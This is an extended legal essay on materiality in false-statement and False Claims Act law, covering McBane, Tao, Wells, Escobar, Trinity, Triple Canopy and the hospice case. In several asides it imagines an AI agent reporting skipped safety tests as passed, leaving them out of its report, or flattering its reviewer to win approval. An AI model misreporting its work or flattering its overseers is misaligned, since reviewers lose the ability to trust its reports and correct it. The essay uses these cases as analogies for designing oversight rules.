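Carl McBane, a police sergeant in McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, told FBI agents a lie that had almost no chance of deceiving them. He had charged a friend $80 for a rifle that his department had confiscated, and the friend was an FBI informant. When McBane learned that the FBI was asking questions, he arranged to get back the rifle and a second gun he had sold. The informant let agents photograph both guns, then returned them while wearing a recording device. Two weeks later, the same agents went to McBane's house, and he told them that the guns had never left police custody.

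The government conceded that this lie was not capable of influencing those agents. Judge Smith (2005) still upheld the conviction for the Third Circuit in *United States of America v. Carl D. Mcbane*. He treated a "natural tendency" as a property of the statement itself, so it was enough that the lie was "of a type capable of influencing a reasonable decisionmaker". A denial like McBane's could normally send investigators after another suspect or persuade them to close the case. McBane had testified that he hoped the agents would leave him alone. Smith also quoted *Brogan*, where Scalia wrote that it would be "exceedingly strange" to make the crime depend on how credulous the investigator was.

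An advantage of this reading is that a liar's guilt doesn't depend on how much the agents already know. But if everyone agrees that a lie could not have influenced its audience, calling it material is hard to reconcile with the phrase "capable of influencing." Smith addressed this problem by emphasizing "natural tendency" and imagining an ordinary investigation in place of the real one.

Officials who have already made up their minds raise a similar problem. In *United States v. Williams* (2019), a veteran seeking benefits testified falsely at an informal hearing about serving overseas. The official in charge had decided beforehand that his testimony would not change her view that he had never served there. The Tenth Circuit held that the lie was still material to her decision, which she did not make until almost a year later. In *United States v. Edgar* (1996), a case that Smith relied on,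 a man left his self-employment off his federal workers' compensation forms. He argued that officials had already decided to refuse him and that he had filed the forms late. The First Circuit found the omission material because information about work tends to influence how much a claimant receives.

### When the agency had nothing to decide

Feng Tao was a chemistry professor at the University of Kansas whose research was funded by the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. In 2018 he was trying to set up a laboratory at Fuzhou University in China, which had offered him a full-time post, and he hid this from Kansas. That September he submitted the university's annual disclosure form and left the section for outside commitments blank. The FBI had begun investigating him after a visiting scholar who had demanded $300,000 from him accused him of spying, but it found no evidence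 of espionage. Prosecutors brought ten other charges, and by the time of the appeal only the conviction for the disclosure form remained.

Grant officials testified that they would want to know about foreign support when considering a proposal. But Kansas had sent its last proposals for Tao's research in 2017, and both agencies had funded them before he submitted the form. In *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Judge Moritz (2024) concluded for the Tenth Circuit that there was no funding decision left for the form to influence. She accepted that a lie can be material even if no official relies on it or considers it, but she required "an actual decision" that the lie could have affected. The government had identified no such decision at trial, so the court ordered Tao's acquittal.

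One judge dissented, relying on *McBane*. In the dissent's view, it was enough that the form withheld the type of information agencies want when they award grants, even if they had no grant to award at the time. Moritz replied that *McBane* made the test objective, so an official's private views do not matter, but did not remove the need for a decision. That is a narrow reading of Smith's opinion. He had asked whether a lie must be capable of influencing an actual, particular decision, and answered that it need only be of a type that could influence a decision. The outcomes are easier to reconcile than the language, because the agents at McBane's door presumably still had to choose what to do about him, even if the choice was easy, while the grant agencies had no proposal from Tao in front of them.

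Other reversals show that even a lie meant to deceive an agency can be immaterial. Leslie Camick filed a provisional patent application under the name Wayne Camick. A jury convicted him of making a material false statement to the Patent Office, along with mail fraud, identity theft and other crimes, according to Judge McHugh's 2015 opinion for the Tenth Circuit. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, explains that he meant the false name to mislead the office, but the court found it immaterial. A provisional application fixes a priority date, and Camick abandoned his.

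ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Distinguishes "Bad Acts" From "Crimes" In Reversing False Statements Conviction* describes *United States v. Johnson*, a 2021 case in which the Third Circuit reversed a conviction over a fabricated court filing because the falsehood was not material. The firm, which later defended Tao, also says that lying to the FBI about where you spent Thanksgiving is probably not material unless the FBI is investigating you for a robbery that took place that day.

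Timing would also matter for the AI agent that reported skipped safety tests as passed. If it filed the report after the reviewer had released the model, and the reviewer had no further say, the report could not have influenced any decision and would be immaterial under *Tao*. If the reviewer could withdraw the model at any time, the report could arguably still influence that decision. The grant agencies had a similar power, since they suspended Tao's grants after his arrest, but the government's evidence concerned only the two proposals. A company could avoid this dispute by stating in its rules that keeping a model in use is itself an oversight decision.

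### Lies to banks

*Gaudin* also changed the government's position on lies to banks. Prosecutors had charged Jerry Wells and Kenneth Steele, the copier-leasing executives, with "material" false statements, and the trial judge had decided materiality himself. After *Gaudin*, that could undo the convictions. The government then argued for the first time that the bank statute had never required materiality, so the judge's mistake did no harm. Most appeals courts that had considered the question thought the statute did require it. Justice Souter agreed with the government in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Wells et al* (1997).

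Souter also had to deal with the common law. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that laws against false statements had inherited the materiality requirement from perjury. Souter pointed out that perjury had also required an oath, yet nobody thought that every law against false statements covered only sworn ones. He also relied on *Kay v. United States* (1938). Kay had overstated her claims to a federal home-loan agency by two to four times, and she argued that her figures could not have influenced any loan. The Supreme Court had answered that a person who lies to mislead officials cannot defend herself by saying that the information was unimportant.

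Stevens thought *Kay* concerned reliance. He considered information material if it "could have played a proper role" in approving the loan, and Kay's inflated figures plainly could have. He also counted 42 federal provisions on false statements that mention materiality and 54 that do not, and saw no meaningful difference between the two groups in subject or penalty. He inferred that Congress had meant to require materiality in all of them. Souter replied that this would make the mention of materiality in the 42 provisions pointless.

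Stevens did not believe that Congress meant to threaten people with thirty years in prison for immaterial falsehoods told to flatter a loan officer, and he thought such flattery was common. Souter repeated Scalia's answer from *Kungys*, that prosecutors would seldom be able to prove that someone told an immaterial lie to curry favour. That answer fits flattery poorly, since people flatter because it works. Stevens could treat flattery as immaterial only because he asked whether the information could have played a *proper* role in the decision. An AI agent that falsely praised its reviewer's judgment to get a quicker approval would break a rule modelled on the bank statute, even though the praise would not be material under Stevens's definition.

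### Trivial lies

Section 1001 requires materiality, but so weakly that prosecutors can use small lies to punish people whose other conduct they cannot prove was criminal. Boffil-Rivera's conviction for lying, for example, stood even though the gun charge did not. Investigators can also ask questions they already know the answers to, as they did in *Brogan*. According to the law-journal article *1001 Is the Loneliest Number*, Scalia declined to exempt Brogan's simple "no" because the statute covers "any" false statement.

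The main reply is that officials need truthful answers whether or not they can catch the lies. Scalia wrote in *Brogan* that a falsehood relevant to an investigation always carries some risk of perverting it. Prosecutors must also prove that the speaker lied knowingly and willfully, and since *Gaudin* they have had to persuade a jury that the lie was material.

These safeguards do not cover all trivial lies equally well. *Tao* protects people whose lies relate to no pending decision, but it does little for someone whose lie could have had only a tiny effect on a decision an agency was actually making. Gaudin's entries on line 303 could be off by as little as $31, and the Supreme Court held only that a jury had to decide whether they were material. The protection can also come late. Tao was arrested in August 2019, and the Tenth Circuit did not order his acquittal until July 2024.

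## Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016): unlicensed clinicians and the demanding standard

The False Claims Act (FCA), a civil statute against knowingly false claims for government money, defines "material" in the same terms that courts use under Section 1001. But in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the Act's materiality standard is "demanding". Lawyers have argued ever since about whether he made the test stricter or only explained how to apply it.

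Congress passed the Act in 1863, after contractors had billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods during the Civil War. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty, which was up to $10,000 per claim when the Supreme Court heard the case. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the plaintiff doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Private citizens, known as relators, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what they recover.

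### The clinic in Lawrence

Yarushka Rivera was a Massachusetts teenager covered by Medicaid, the joint state and federal health program for poor and disabled people. From 2004 she was treated for behavioural problems at Arbour Counseling Services, a clinic in Lawrence owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. In May 2009, after a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, she reacted badly to a drug that someone at Arbour had prescribed. She later went to hospital with a seizure, and in October she had another and died, aged 17.

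A counsellor at the clinic then told her mother, Carmen Correa, and her stepfather, Julio Escobar, that few of the staff were licensed and that supervision was minimal. Only one of the five people who had treated Yarushka had the proper licence. The woman who diagnosed her claimed to be a psychologist with a doctorate, but the degree came from an unaccredited internet college and the state had refused her a licence. The supposed psychiatrist who prescribed the drug was a nurse with no authority to prescribe unsupervised. About 23 Arbour employees lacked licences to provide mental health services.

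Arbour disclosed none of this in its bills to Medicaid. It used payment codes for services such as individual and family therapy, and identification numbers that correspond to particular job titles. One employee had registered for a clinical social worker's number without the necessary credentials. The payment codes alone implied qualified care. Judge Stahl (2016) explained for the First Circuit in *US, ex rel. Escobar, et al v. Universal Health Services, Inc* that the state's billing manual defined each type of therapy as a service that a professional staff member performs, and the regulations specified who qualified as one.

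The couple complained to state agencies, which eventually found violations of more than a dozen regulations. In 2011 the couple also sued under the FCA. The federal government declined to join the suit. The trial judge dismissed it before anyone had presented evidence, so the higher courts took the couple's allegations as true.

### A true bill that misled

Universal Health argued that a bill makes no representation about whether the sender has followed the regulations, and that a hidden violation should count only if the government had expressly labelled the broken rule a condition of payment. Thomas rejected both arguments. He wrote that Arbour's bills were half-truths, like a résumé that lists a person's past jobs and then "retirement" without mentioning that the retirement was a prison term for a $12 million bank fraud. Anyone who learned that a social worker at a Massachusetts clinic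 had counselled a teenager would probably assume the social worker was qualified.

This holding made materiality more important. A company that bills the government may be subject to thousands of rules, and a bill that doesn't disclose a breach of any one of them could be a half-truth. Thomas wrote that courts could limit this liability through "strict enforcement" of the materiality and scienter requirements.

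Before Escobar, courts had no uniform materiality rule for FCA cases. Three defence lawyers at WilmerHale, writing in The Journal of Federal Agency Action (2026), describe materiality before 2016 as "often an afterthought". Some appeals courts had not decided whether the Act required it. Most used the natural-tendency test. The Eighth Circuit was stricter and asked whether the government would actually have paid if it had known the truth.

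That stricter test comes from *Costner v. URS Consultants* (1998), in which the Eighth Circuit limited the Act to conduct with the "purpose and effect" of making the government pay money "it is not obligated to pay". A lie that changed nothing has no such effect, but the court's wording also refers to what the government owes. That can differ from what the government would have paid, because an agency can choose to pay a bill it has the right to refuse. The difference between having a right to refuse and actually refusing became central in *Escobar*.

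### What makes a fact material

Thomas started with the statutory definition. It covers falsehoods with "a natural tendency to influence" whether money or property changes hands, and falsehoods "capable of influencing" that outcome. The Supreme Court had adopted the same wording in *Kungys*, which concerned citizenship rather than payment, and Thomas cited that case.

It was unclear, however, whether the definition applied. Yarushka's parents relied on the provision covering false claims, which does not contain the word "material", although a neighbouring provision on false statements does. The materiality requirement for false claims might therefore come from the definition or from the common law of fraud. Thomas declined to choose between them. He wrote that under "any understanding of the concept", materiality looks to "the effect on the likely or actual behavior of the recipient", a phrase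 he took from a treatise on contracts.

The phrase shifts attention from the statement to the person who receives it, which makes it harder to disregard that person, as the Third Circuit had in *McBane*. The words "likely or actual" also let an accuser rely on what the recipient would probably have done, without proving what the recipient would in fact have done.

Thomas next cited the Restatement of Torts, which the Supreme Court had already used in *Neder*. Under the Restatement, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable person, or if the defendant had reason to know that it mattered to this recipient. Contract law has a similar pair of rules. The first test applies to Arbour, since almost anyone paying for psychiatric care would want to know whether the person presented as a psychiatrist actually was one. The second would cover an agency that cared about something most people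 would not, if the contractor had reason to know that.

Neither route requires proof that the recipient would have refused, because people often care about a fact and go ahead anyway. Yet Thomas added a footnote that includes stricter definitions. Under one, a misrepresentation is material if the other party would not have acted without it. Another comes from a 1931 New York opinion by Benjamin Cardozo about a land sale, in which the seller mentioned two planned streets but not a third that might cut through the property. Cardozo asked whether the misrepresentation "went to the very essence of the bargain". The footnote also cites the natural-tendency wording, and Thomas did not explain how these definitions fit together.

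Thomas wrote that a requirement does not become material merely because the government labels it a condition of payment. Otherwise, agencies could attach the label to every rule, and contractors could not tell which ones mattered. A requirement can also be material without the label. In his example, the government orders guns but forgets to specify that they must shoot. A seller who knows that the government routinely cancels contracts for guns that don't shoot knows that the requirement is material. Even without that knowledge, a seller who fails to realize that the requirement is material is at least reckless, because any reasonable person would realize it.

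The government's legal right to refuse payment does not make a violation material either. The government had argued that a violation is material whenever the defendant knows it entitles the government to withhold payment. At oral argument, its lawyer accepted that if a contract for health services also required American-made staplers, a contractor who billed without disclosing its use of foreign ones would violate the Act. This would be true even if the government routinely paid such bills knowing about the staplers. Thomas added that, on this view, if a contract required compliance with the entire U.S. Code, failing to mention any breach of it would always be material. He called this an "extraordinarily expansive view of liability".

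Finally, materiality "cannot be found where noncompliance is minor or insubstantial". Thomas did not define those words, but the stapler example gives some idea of what he meant.

In the example of the skipped safety tests, a release policy that made every test a condition of approval would therefore be only one piece of evidence on materiality. A record of reviewers knowingly waiving those three tests could outweigh it.

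### Refusals and payments as evidence

Thomas described three kinds of evidence about how the government treats a requirement. The first, which favours the accuser, is proof that the defendant knows the government "consistently refuses to pay" in ordinary cases where a contractor has broken the same requirement. This also helps the accuser prove scienter, because Thomas wrote that the defendant must have knowingly violated a requirement that it "knows is material" to the payment decision.

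The second kind of evidence concerns the particular claim in dispute. Thomas considered it "very strong evidence" that a requirement is immaterial if the government pays the claim in full despite actual knowledge of the violation. Nobody has to guess what the official would have done on learning the truth, because the official knew it and paid. The evidence is weaker if the government paid only part of the bill, which suggests that the violation affected the price, or if the official had heard only a rumour.

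The third kind is a general practice of paying similar claims in full, again with actual knowledge of the violations. Thomas called this only "strong" evidence, presumably because one claim can differ from another. He also limited it to cases where the government "has signaled no change in position", so an agency that has been lenient can announce that it will be stricter.

An agency's continued payments can be hard to interpret. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2018) discusses a suit against the drug company Gilead. Former employees alleged that Gilead had secretly bought an ingredient for its HIV drugs from an unregistered Chinese plant while telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it came from South Korea. Federal agencies kept paying for the drugs after learning of the allegations. The government lawyers pointed out that an agency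 may keep paying because it is still investigating and needs to keep a program running, because it has wrongly concluded that nothing happened, or because it expects the company to comply from now on. Continued payment implies that the requirement was immaterial only if the agency decided that the violation was not serious enough to justify refusing payment.

The warning is fair, but it comes from lawyers for the party whose payments needed explaining, and an agency could use the same list to excuse nearly any payment. The Department of Justice also conceded that, because the FDA rarely withdraws a drug's approval even when it finds a violation, a relator who claims it would have done so must ordinarily allege "substantially more" than the violation.

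The Gilead suit also shows that gathering this kind of evidence can burden an agency. The government planned to have the case dismissed if it returned to the trial court. It had investigated the allegations itself and feared that a fight over "exactly what the government knew and when" would distract the FDA from protecting public health. Asking whether a lie had a natural tendency to influence an agency is less intrusive, because a court can often answer that question from the rules the agency applies.

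### Back in the First Circuit

The Supreme Court sent Yarushka's case back to the First Circuit to decide whether her parents' allegations met the standard. The day after the decision, Ronald Mann predicted in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud*, on SCOTUSblog, that Universal Health had a strong chance of winning. He based his prediction on how Massachusetts had behaved. After a full investigation, the state had settled for a nominal fine and better training, and had neither cancelled the contract nor tried to recover the money.

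The First Circuit ruled against the company in November 2016 with "little difficulty". Stahl gave three reasons. First, the state had made compliance with the staffing rules a condition of payment, which was relevant though no longer decisive. Second, the rules were central to what Medicaid was buying, namely treatment by "licensed professionals, not charlatans". He compared the violations to a shipment of guns that could not fire. Third, nothing in the complaint showed that the state had paid these bills knowing about the violations.

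On that last point, Stahl looked at who knew what, and when. The bills in the complaint were for Yarushka's treatment, which ended in October 2009. The public health department did not confirm the extent of the violations until March 2012. Some regulators may have heard complaints in 2009 and 2010, but Stahl distinguished hearing allegations from knowing about actual violations. The Medicaid agency that paid the bills was a separate body, and the complaint did not suggest that it had heard even the allegations. Stahl refused to make the parents find out how the agency treated other patients' bills, partly because privacy law would probably have stopped them.

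Mann had treated the state's mild response as evidence of what it would have done before paying. That inference has some force, but a regulator deciding how to deal with a clinic that has agreed to reform faces a different question from an insurer deciding whether to pay for an unlicensed psychiatrist. The First Circuit's ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and Stahl acknowledged that later evidence might show the state had kept paying after it learned the truth.

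The same court had ruled for the parents in 2015, when it treated the regulations as conclusive proof of materiality. It reached the same result under the demanding standard, but the facts were so extreme that the decision offers little guidance for closer cases.

### Did the test change?

Much of Thomas's language supports the view that he raised the threshold. He called the standard "demanding" and "rigorous" and wrote that the Act does not exist to punish "garden-variety breaches of contract or regulatory violations". The material facts in his examples would have changed the outcome if known. In a 1943 case, contractors had rigged their bids for federally funded projects, and the government would never have paid if its agents had known. In Cardozo's land case, nobody could reasonably say that the buyer would have signed after hearing about the third street. Thomas described the staffing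 rules in Yarushka's case as allegedly "so central" that Medicaid would not have paid had it known of the violations. Mann concluded that a fact is material only if it determines the outcome.

Many judges have since focused on the essence of the bargain. The Journal of Federal Agency Action gives the example of *Taylor v. Boyko* (2022), in which a medical practice billed Medicare after its corporate certificate had lapsed. The Fourth Circuit found the lapse immaterial and contrasted it with a doctor's missing medical licence, which would probably be central. In *McBride v. Halliburton* (2017), a relator alleged that a company had inflated headcounts on a military logistics contract. The D.C. Circuit found this immaterial because the headcounts did not affect what the company charged.

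"Essence of the bargain" appears in *Escobar* only in a footnote, as one of several definitions of materiality. Justice Thomas also refused to make any single fact decisive, and he relied on the Restatement. If he had meant to require proof that the government would have refused payment, he would not have needed most of this.

The Justice Department reached the opposite conclusion from Mann. According to *The essence of the bargain* (Granston, Fulham and colleagues, 2026), the department argued in its 2016 brief to the First Circuit that nobody has to prove the government "would actually have denied payment". It said the violation need only have had "the capacity" to affect the decision, and that courts should judge this by weighing all the factors together. The government argued in briefs that year that *Escobar* had "reaffirmed" the natural-tendency test, according to the National Law Review.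 The Taxpayers Against Fraud Education Fund, which supports whistleblowers, made a similar case to the same court in its brief, *U.S. ex rel. Escobar v. Universal Health Service II* (2016).

The text also supports this reading. Congress enacted the definition, and Thomas quoted it without criticism. He cited *Kungys* and *Neder* as earlier uses of the same wording, and he called his own standard "familiar". The Seventh Circuit's later ruling in *Streck v. Eli Lilly* (2025) supports it too. According to the case-law site Casemine, the court held that a jury instruction on materiality could simply use the statutory definition, which would be strange if *Escobar* had replaced that definition with something stricter.

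The stapler example is harder to explain on the capacity reading. If the government may refuse to pay a contractor who uses foreign staplers, then learning about the staplers is capable of leading some official to refuse. Yet Thomas held that the right to refuse does not establish materiality. So "capable" must require more than a mere possibility of influence, at least under this statute.

The Department of Justice came close to accepting this in 2018. Its brief in the Gilead case described the inquiry as one into "the likely effect of accurate information" on payment. It defended the relators' complaint by arguing that one could reasonably infer from the allegations that the government would have withheld payment if it had known everything. Both statements concern probability, which is a stricter test than a capacity to influence. According to JD Supra's *False Claims Act Fundamentals*,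 the department has also acknowledged that it is "exceedingly rare" for a violation to be material when the government has kept paying with full knowledge of it.

A payment record that helps the accuser under the *Kungys* test could help the defence under *Escobar*. Suppose an agency discovered that unlicensed clinicians had provided the services in a hundred earlier bills, then refused twenty of the bills and paid the other eighty in full. Under *Kungys*, a one-in-five chance of refusal could make a false bill material. Under *Escobar*, the defendant would argue that the eighty payments are strong evidence that the licensing requirement is immaterial. The relator could reply that licences are central to the service and that payment history is only one factor.

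*Escobar* is probably best read as keeping the natural-tendency wording but narrowing what satisfies it. A remote chance that an official would have objected is no longer enough when the official's own conduct suggests they would not have. But Thomas did not adopt the Eighth Circuit's outcome test, so a relator can still win without proving that the government would have refused to pay.

### The dispute in 2026

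Courts have not agreed on a uniform test in the ten years since *Escobar*. The Journal of Federal Agency Action reports that the Third Circuit treats materiality as a holistic inquiry, while some other appeals courts use Thomas's factors almost as a checklist. The Fourth Circuit wrote in 2025 that the fraud must be "so central to" the contract's purpose that the government would not have paid if it had known, which is close to a but-for rule. Judges also disagree about whose reaction counts. The Tenth Circuit concluded in 2020 that *Escobar* focuses on the likely reaction of the actual recipient, but the same year the Eleventh Circuit doubted that the Supreme Court had abandoned an objective standard.

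The government has added to the uncertainty. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a criminal fraud case that left the materiality standard open, its lawyers told the Supreme Court that *Escobar* had adopted an "essence of the bargain" standard. The majority said the demanding approach resembled "a but-for standard". Granston and colleagues, who defend companies against FCA claims, argue that defendants can now quote both statements against the government. *An Underused, Powerful Tool Can Fend Off False Claim Act Charges* (2026), which Granston co-wrote for Bloomberg Law, describes the current FCA standard as significantly uncertain.

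The uncertainty matters for the government's campaign against corporate diversity programs. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a March 2026 executive order that requires federal contractors to certify that they do not engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities". A month earlier, Brenna Jenny, a senior Justice Department official, had called compliance with anti-discrimination law a core condition of federal funding. Under *Escobar*, the new certification requirement is relevant to materiality but cannot prove it alone. Defendants can point out that earlier administrations paid contractors while encouraging diversity programs. That history should carry less weight for bills sent after the order, because the government has signalled a change in position.

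Relators still lose cases because they do not support their claims of materiality with enough detail. Sidley's *Strictly Enforcing Rule 9(b), Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of FCA Claim* (2026) describes a February ruling against a relator who alleged that a company's shipping practices had made its diagnostic devices defective. In August the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit alleging that a pharmacy had dispensed medicines, including opioids, to care-home residents without valid prescriptions. Skadden's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Potential Path to Dismissal of Outsiders' Qui Tam Actions* (2026) sets out those allegations, and Mealey's *7th Circuit Affirms Ruling Tossing FCA Suit Alleging Medicare Prescription Fraud* (2026) reports that the complaint failed "to allege materiality". Dispensing medicines without a valid prescription sounds nearly as serious as treating patients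 without a licence, so a serious accusation does not guarantee that a suit will survive.

In another case before the Seventh Circuit, relators accuse the SuperValu pharmacy chains of reporting their retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid when they usually charged customers less. In a brief filed in March, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court to reject a "money-is-material" rule, under which any falsehood that affected the amount paid would automatically be material. Although a payer normally cares about price, such a rule would make a single fact decisive, which Thomas said courts should not do.

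Courts also disagree about whether a defendant must know that a falsehood is material. Thomas's opinion suggests so, but the Fifth Circuit held in *Montcrief* (2025) that the requirement applies only to misleading omissions. The defendant, a Texas vascular surgery practice, had billed Medicare twice for the same services or for work it had not finished. Defence lawyers objected in Bloomberg Law that nothing in the Act sets a different state-of-mind requirement for outright lies. If the Fifth Circuit is right, then under a rule modelled on the Act, an agent that left three skipped tests out of its report could defend itself by showing that it had judged them unimportant, but an agent that reported them as passed could not.

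## Trinity Industries and Triple Canopy (2017): what the government did after learning the truth

Under *Escobar*, a defendant can argue that a violation was immaterial because the government learned of it and paid anyway. In 2017, two federal appeals courts considered evidence of the government's reaction in cases decided less than five months apart. The Fifth Circuit threw out a judgment of about $663 million against Trinity Industries, a maker of highway guardrails, because the government had kept paying for its product. The Fourth Circuit let a suit proceed against Triple Canopy, a security company whose guards at an Iraqi airbase could not shoot accurately, and treated the government's displeasure as evidence that their marksmanship mattered.

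### A one-inch change to a guardrail

A guardrail with a blunt end can spear a car that hits it head-on. Engineers at Texas A&M University designed the ET-Plus, a steel head that flattens the rail in a crash and pushes it away from the car. Trinity manufactured the ET-Plus and states bought it. The Federal Highway Administration reimbursed the states as long as the agency had accepted the design.

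In 2005 Trinity narrowed a channel in the head from five inches to four and made related changes to its construction. The crash-test report it sent the agency that year didn't mention these changes. Trinity kept issuing certificates that the product met the federal crash-test standard, two of which appear in the *Harman Appendix* (2018), a Supreme Court filing. According to Judge Higginbotham (2017), in *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al*, the company said it had given the university's engineers a drawing of the new head and they had mistakenly left it out of the report. Harman pointed to a 2004 email in which a Trinity executive estimated that the change would save $2 a unit and thought the company could make it "with no announcement" if the engineers agreed.

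The accuser, Joshua Harman, had installed Trinity's products and later competed with Trinity. He toured the country looking for guardrail accidents, collected several guardrail heads, and showed the Highway Administration what he had found in January 2012. Two months later he sued under the FCA. The government declined to join the suit. In June 2014, a month before the trial date, the agency confirmed in a memorandum that the 2005 crash test had used the narrower channel. The agency also described "an unbroken chain of eligibility" for reimbursement since September 2005.

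The first trial ended in a mistrial. In October 2014 a second jury found for Harman and put the government's loss at $175 million. According to JD Supra's *No Fraud at All*, the Act trebled that sum to $525 million, and the judge added $8,250 for each of 16,771 false certifications, or another $138.4 million.

Higginbotham doubted that Harman had proved falsity or scienter. Federal policy left some decisions about retesting to "good engineering judgment", so Trinity may not have had to report the change. But he reversed the judgment on materiality alone. He accepted that a falsehood need only be capable of influencing payment to be material, and that no single fact decides the question. He concluded from other appeals decisions that continued payment after the government learns of an alleged fraud "substantially increases the burden on the relator", and found that Harman had not met that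 burden.

The evidence was stronger than an ordinary record of payment for two reasons. The agency had explicitly approved the product, so nobody had to infer its opinion from its payments. Officials also had a powerful reason to reject a dangerous design, because a mistake would have killed people. After the verdict, the agency ordered new crash tests, and experts inspected more than a thousand installed units. The ET-Plus passed and kept its approval.

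Harman replied that Trinity had obtained the approval by hiding five failed crash tests. Higginbotham found that those tests involved an experimental system, angled away from the road, which Trinity never sold. He also thought the question was how much the agency knew when it wrote the memorandum, not whether Trinity had been candid. Harman himself had told the agency about the changes.

Some states stopped buying the ET-Plus after the verdict, and Harman offered this as proof that the truth mattered to buyers. Higginbotham called the argument question-begging because the states were reacting to the jury's finding of fraud. His objection is sound, and it applies to any attempt to measure a fact's importance by how people respond to a scandal about it.

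Higginbotham's reasoning used the memorandum as evidence on both materiality and falsity. It showed that the narrower channel had not changed the agency's mind about paying, and it came close to a finding that nothing was wrong with the product. Higginbotham wrote that the government had concluded "there was no fraud at all". The trial judge had feared that agencies could forgive completed frauds and so defeat the private suits that Congress had authorized. Higginbotham had a good answer on these facts, because the agency had studied the change before approving it. The answer would be weaker for an agency that merely found it inconvenient to object.

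The memorandum also came nine years after the omission. By then, officials could review video of the crash test and evidence from years of use on the road. An official who had learned in 2005 that the report left out a design change might have delayed approval to ask questions. The FCA ties materiality to payment, so such a delay would not necessarily have made the omission material. A rule that counted the choice to investigate as a decision in itself could make the same omission material.

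### Guards who could not shoot straight

Triple Canopy's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), in which the company asked the Supreme Court to take its case, reprints the Fourth Circuit's two opinions, both written by Judge Shedd. He assumed the allegations were true because there had been no trial.

In June 2009 the government hired Triple Canopy to help guard Al Asad, the second-largest airbase in Iraq, for a year. The last of the contract's twenty responsibilities required every guard to pass a U.S. Army shooting course, with at least 23 hits out of 40 at 25 metres. The company brought in about 332 guards from Uganda, whose files showed passing scores from a course in Kampala. Supervisors at the base soon found that the guards could not set the sights of their rifles or pass the course. When training failed, a supervisor had false scorecards put in the files.

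In May 2010, 40 guards tried to qualify before going on leave, and none succeeded. A supervisor told Omar Badr, a company medic, to fill out scorecards showing 30 or 31 for the men and 24 to 26 for the women. The site manager signed the cards and dated them June. Over the year, Triple Canopy sent twelve invoices, totaling $4.4 million, that listed how many guards had served each month. Badr later sued, and the government took over his claim about Al Asad.

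Shedd gave two reasons for finding the shooting requirement material. First, as a matter of common sense, anyone paying for security in a combat zone would be influenced by learning that the guards "could not, for lack of a better term, shoot straight". Second, the company's cover-up suggested that it knew the requirement was important. He first gave these reasons in 2015. After *Escobar*, the Supreme Court told the Fourth Circuit to reconsider, and in May 2017 Shedd reached the same conclusion. He thought *Escobar* compelled it, since Justice Thomas had used guns that do not fire as his example of an obviously material defect.

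Common sense is a good guide here because marksmanship is central to an armed guard's job. It would have helped little in Trinity's case, where a layperson cannot tell whether an inch of steel matters in a collision. The cover-up is more ambiguous evidence than Shedd allowed. People who falsify a record usually expect trouble if someone reads the true one, but that may mean a reprimand or extra paperwork rather than a refusal to pay. An AI agent might likewise report three skipped tests as passed because its instructions required a complete checklist, even though neither the agent nor the reviewer cared about those tests.

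In 2017 Shedd added a third reason. He counted it as evidence that the falsehood affected the government's decision to pay that the government had not renewed Triple Canopy's contract and had "immediately intervened in the litigation". The dates in the petition undermine this. The contract ended in June 2010, Badr did not sue until March 2011, and the government joined the suit in June 2012, fifteen months later. The company insisted that it was not replaced because of the guards' marksmanship, and quoted a letter in which a government representative praised its staff's "professionalism, work ethic, and integrity". The petition is partisan, but the complaint did not allege that officials knew about the scorecards when they chose another contractor. If they did not know, their choice cannot show how they would have reacted to the truth.

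The Fourth Circuit also reinstated a separate claim over the false scorecards. The trial judge had dismissed it partly because the government never alleged that any official had looked at them. The Fourth Circuit was willing to judge an unread record's materiality by the effect it could have had. This fits the court's 2003 holding that materiality concerns "the potential effect of the false statement when it is made", not its effect once someone discovers it. Under that approach, later conduct can still be relevant, but only as evidence of how an official would have responded at the time.

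Trinity lost at trial but won on appeal because the agency had examined the disputed change and approved it in writing. Triple Canopy was trying to end a case before trial, and the complaint against it came from the government. These differences explain most of why the outcomes differed. In both cases, though, the court agreed with the government about whether it had been wronged. An institution's later view of a falsehood can reflect cost, embarrassment or litigation strategy as well as the importance of the fact.

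### Fifteen years of payments to a hospice

*Escobar* gives weight to payments that the government makes with "actual knowledge" of a violation. A case against Care Alternatives, a hospice company in New Jersey, raised the question of how much an agency has to know. Medicare pays for hospice care only if a doctor certifies that the patient probably has six months or less to live, and the medical record must contain evidence for that prognosis. Patients who choose hospice give up Medicare payment for treatment meant to cure them, so a wrong certification can harm the patient as well as Medicare's budget.

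Four former employees sued Care Alternatives in 2008, alleging that it had billed for patients whose records did not support the prognosis. The company's audits in 2007 had found complete records in only 44 to 57 percent of the charts sampled each quarter. Federal investigators demanded the files of 112 patients in 2009, and in 2015 the government decided not to join the suit. The government kept paying the company throughout and never tried to recover the money. The trial judge therefore ruled that the missing documents were immaterial.

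The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Druding v. Care Alternatives* (2023) summarizes the business side's argument on appeal that no reasonable jury could find that the documents mattered, because the government had investigated, kept paying and taken no steps to get its money back. The argument is serious because an insurer that really regarded a missing record as a reason not to pay would probably have acted on it within fifteen years.

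Judge Krause (2023), writing for the Third Circuit in *United States ex rel. Druding v. Care Alternatives*, rejected the argument and sent the case back. Hospices keep the supporting records in their own files and do not submit them with their bills, so the agency could not have learned of the gaps from the bills. Medicare had already paid the disputed claims from 2006 and 2007 by the time investigators asked for the files. Some employees also testified that the company had told them to alter or rewrite records to "paint a picture" of dying patients. If that was true, those records might have misled the investigators who read them.

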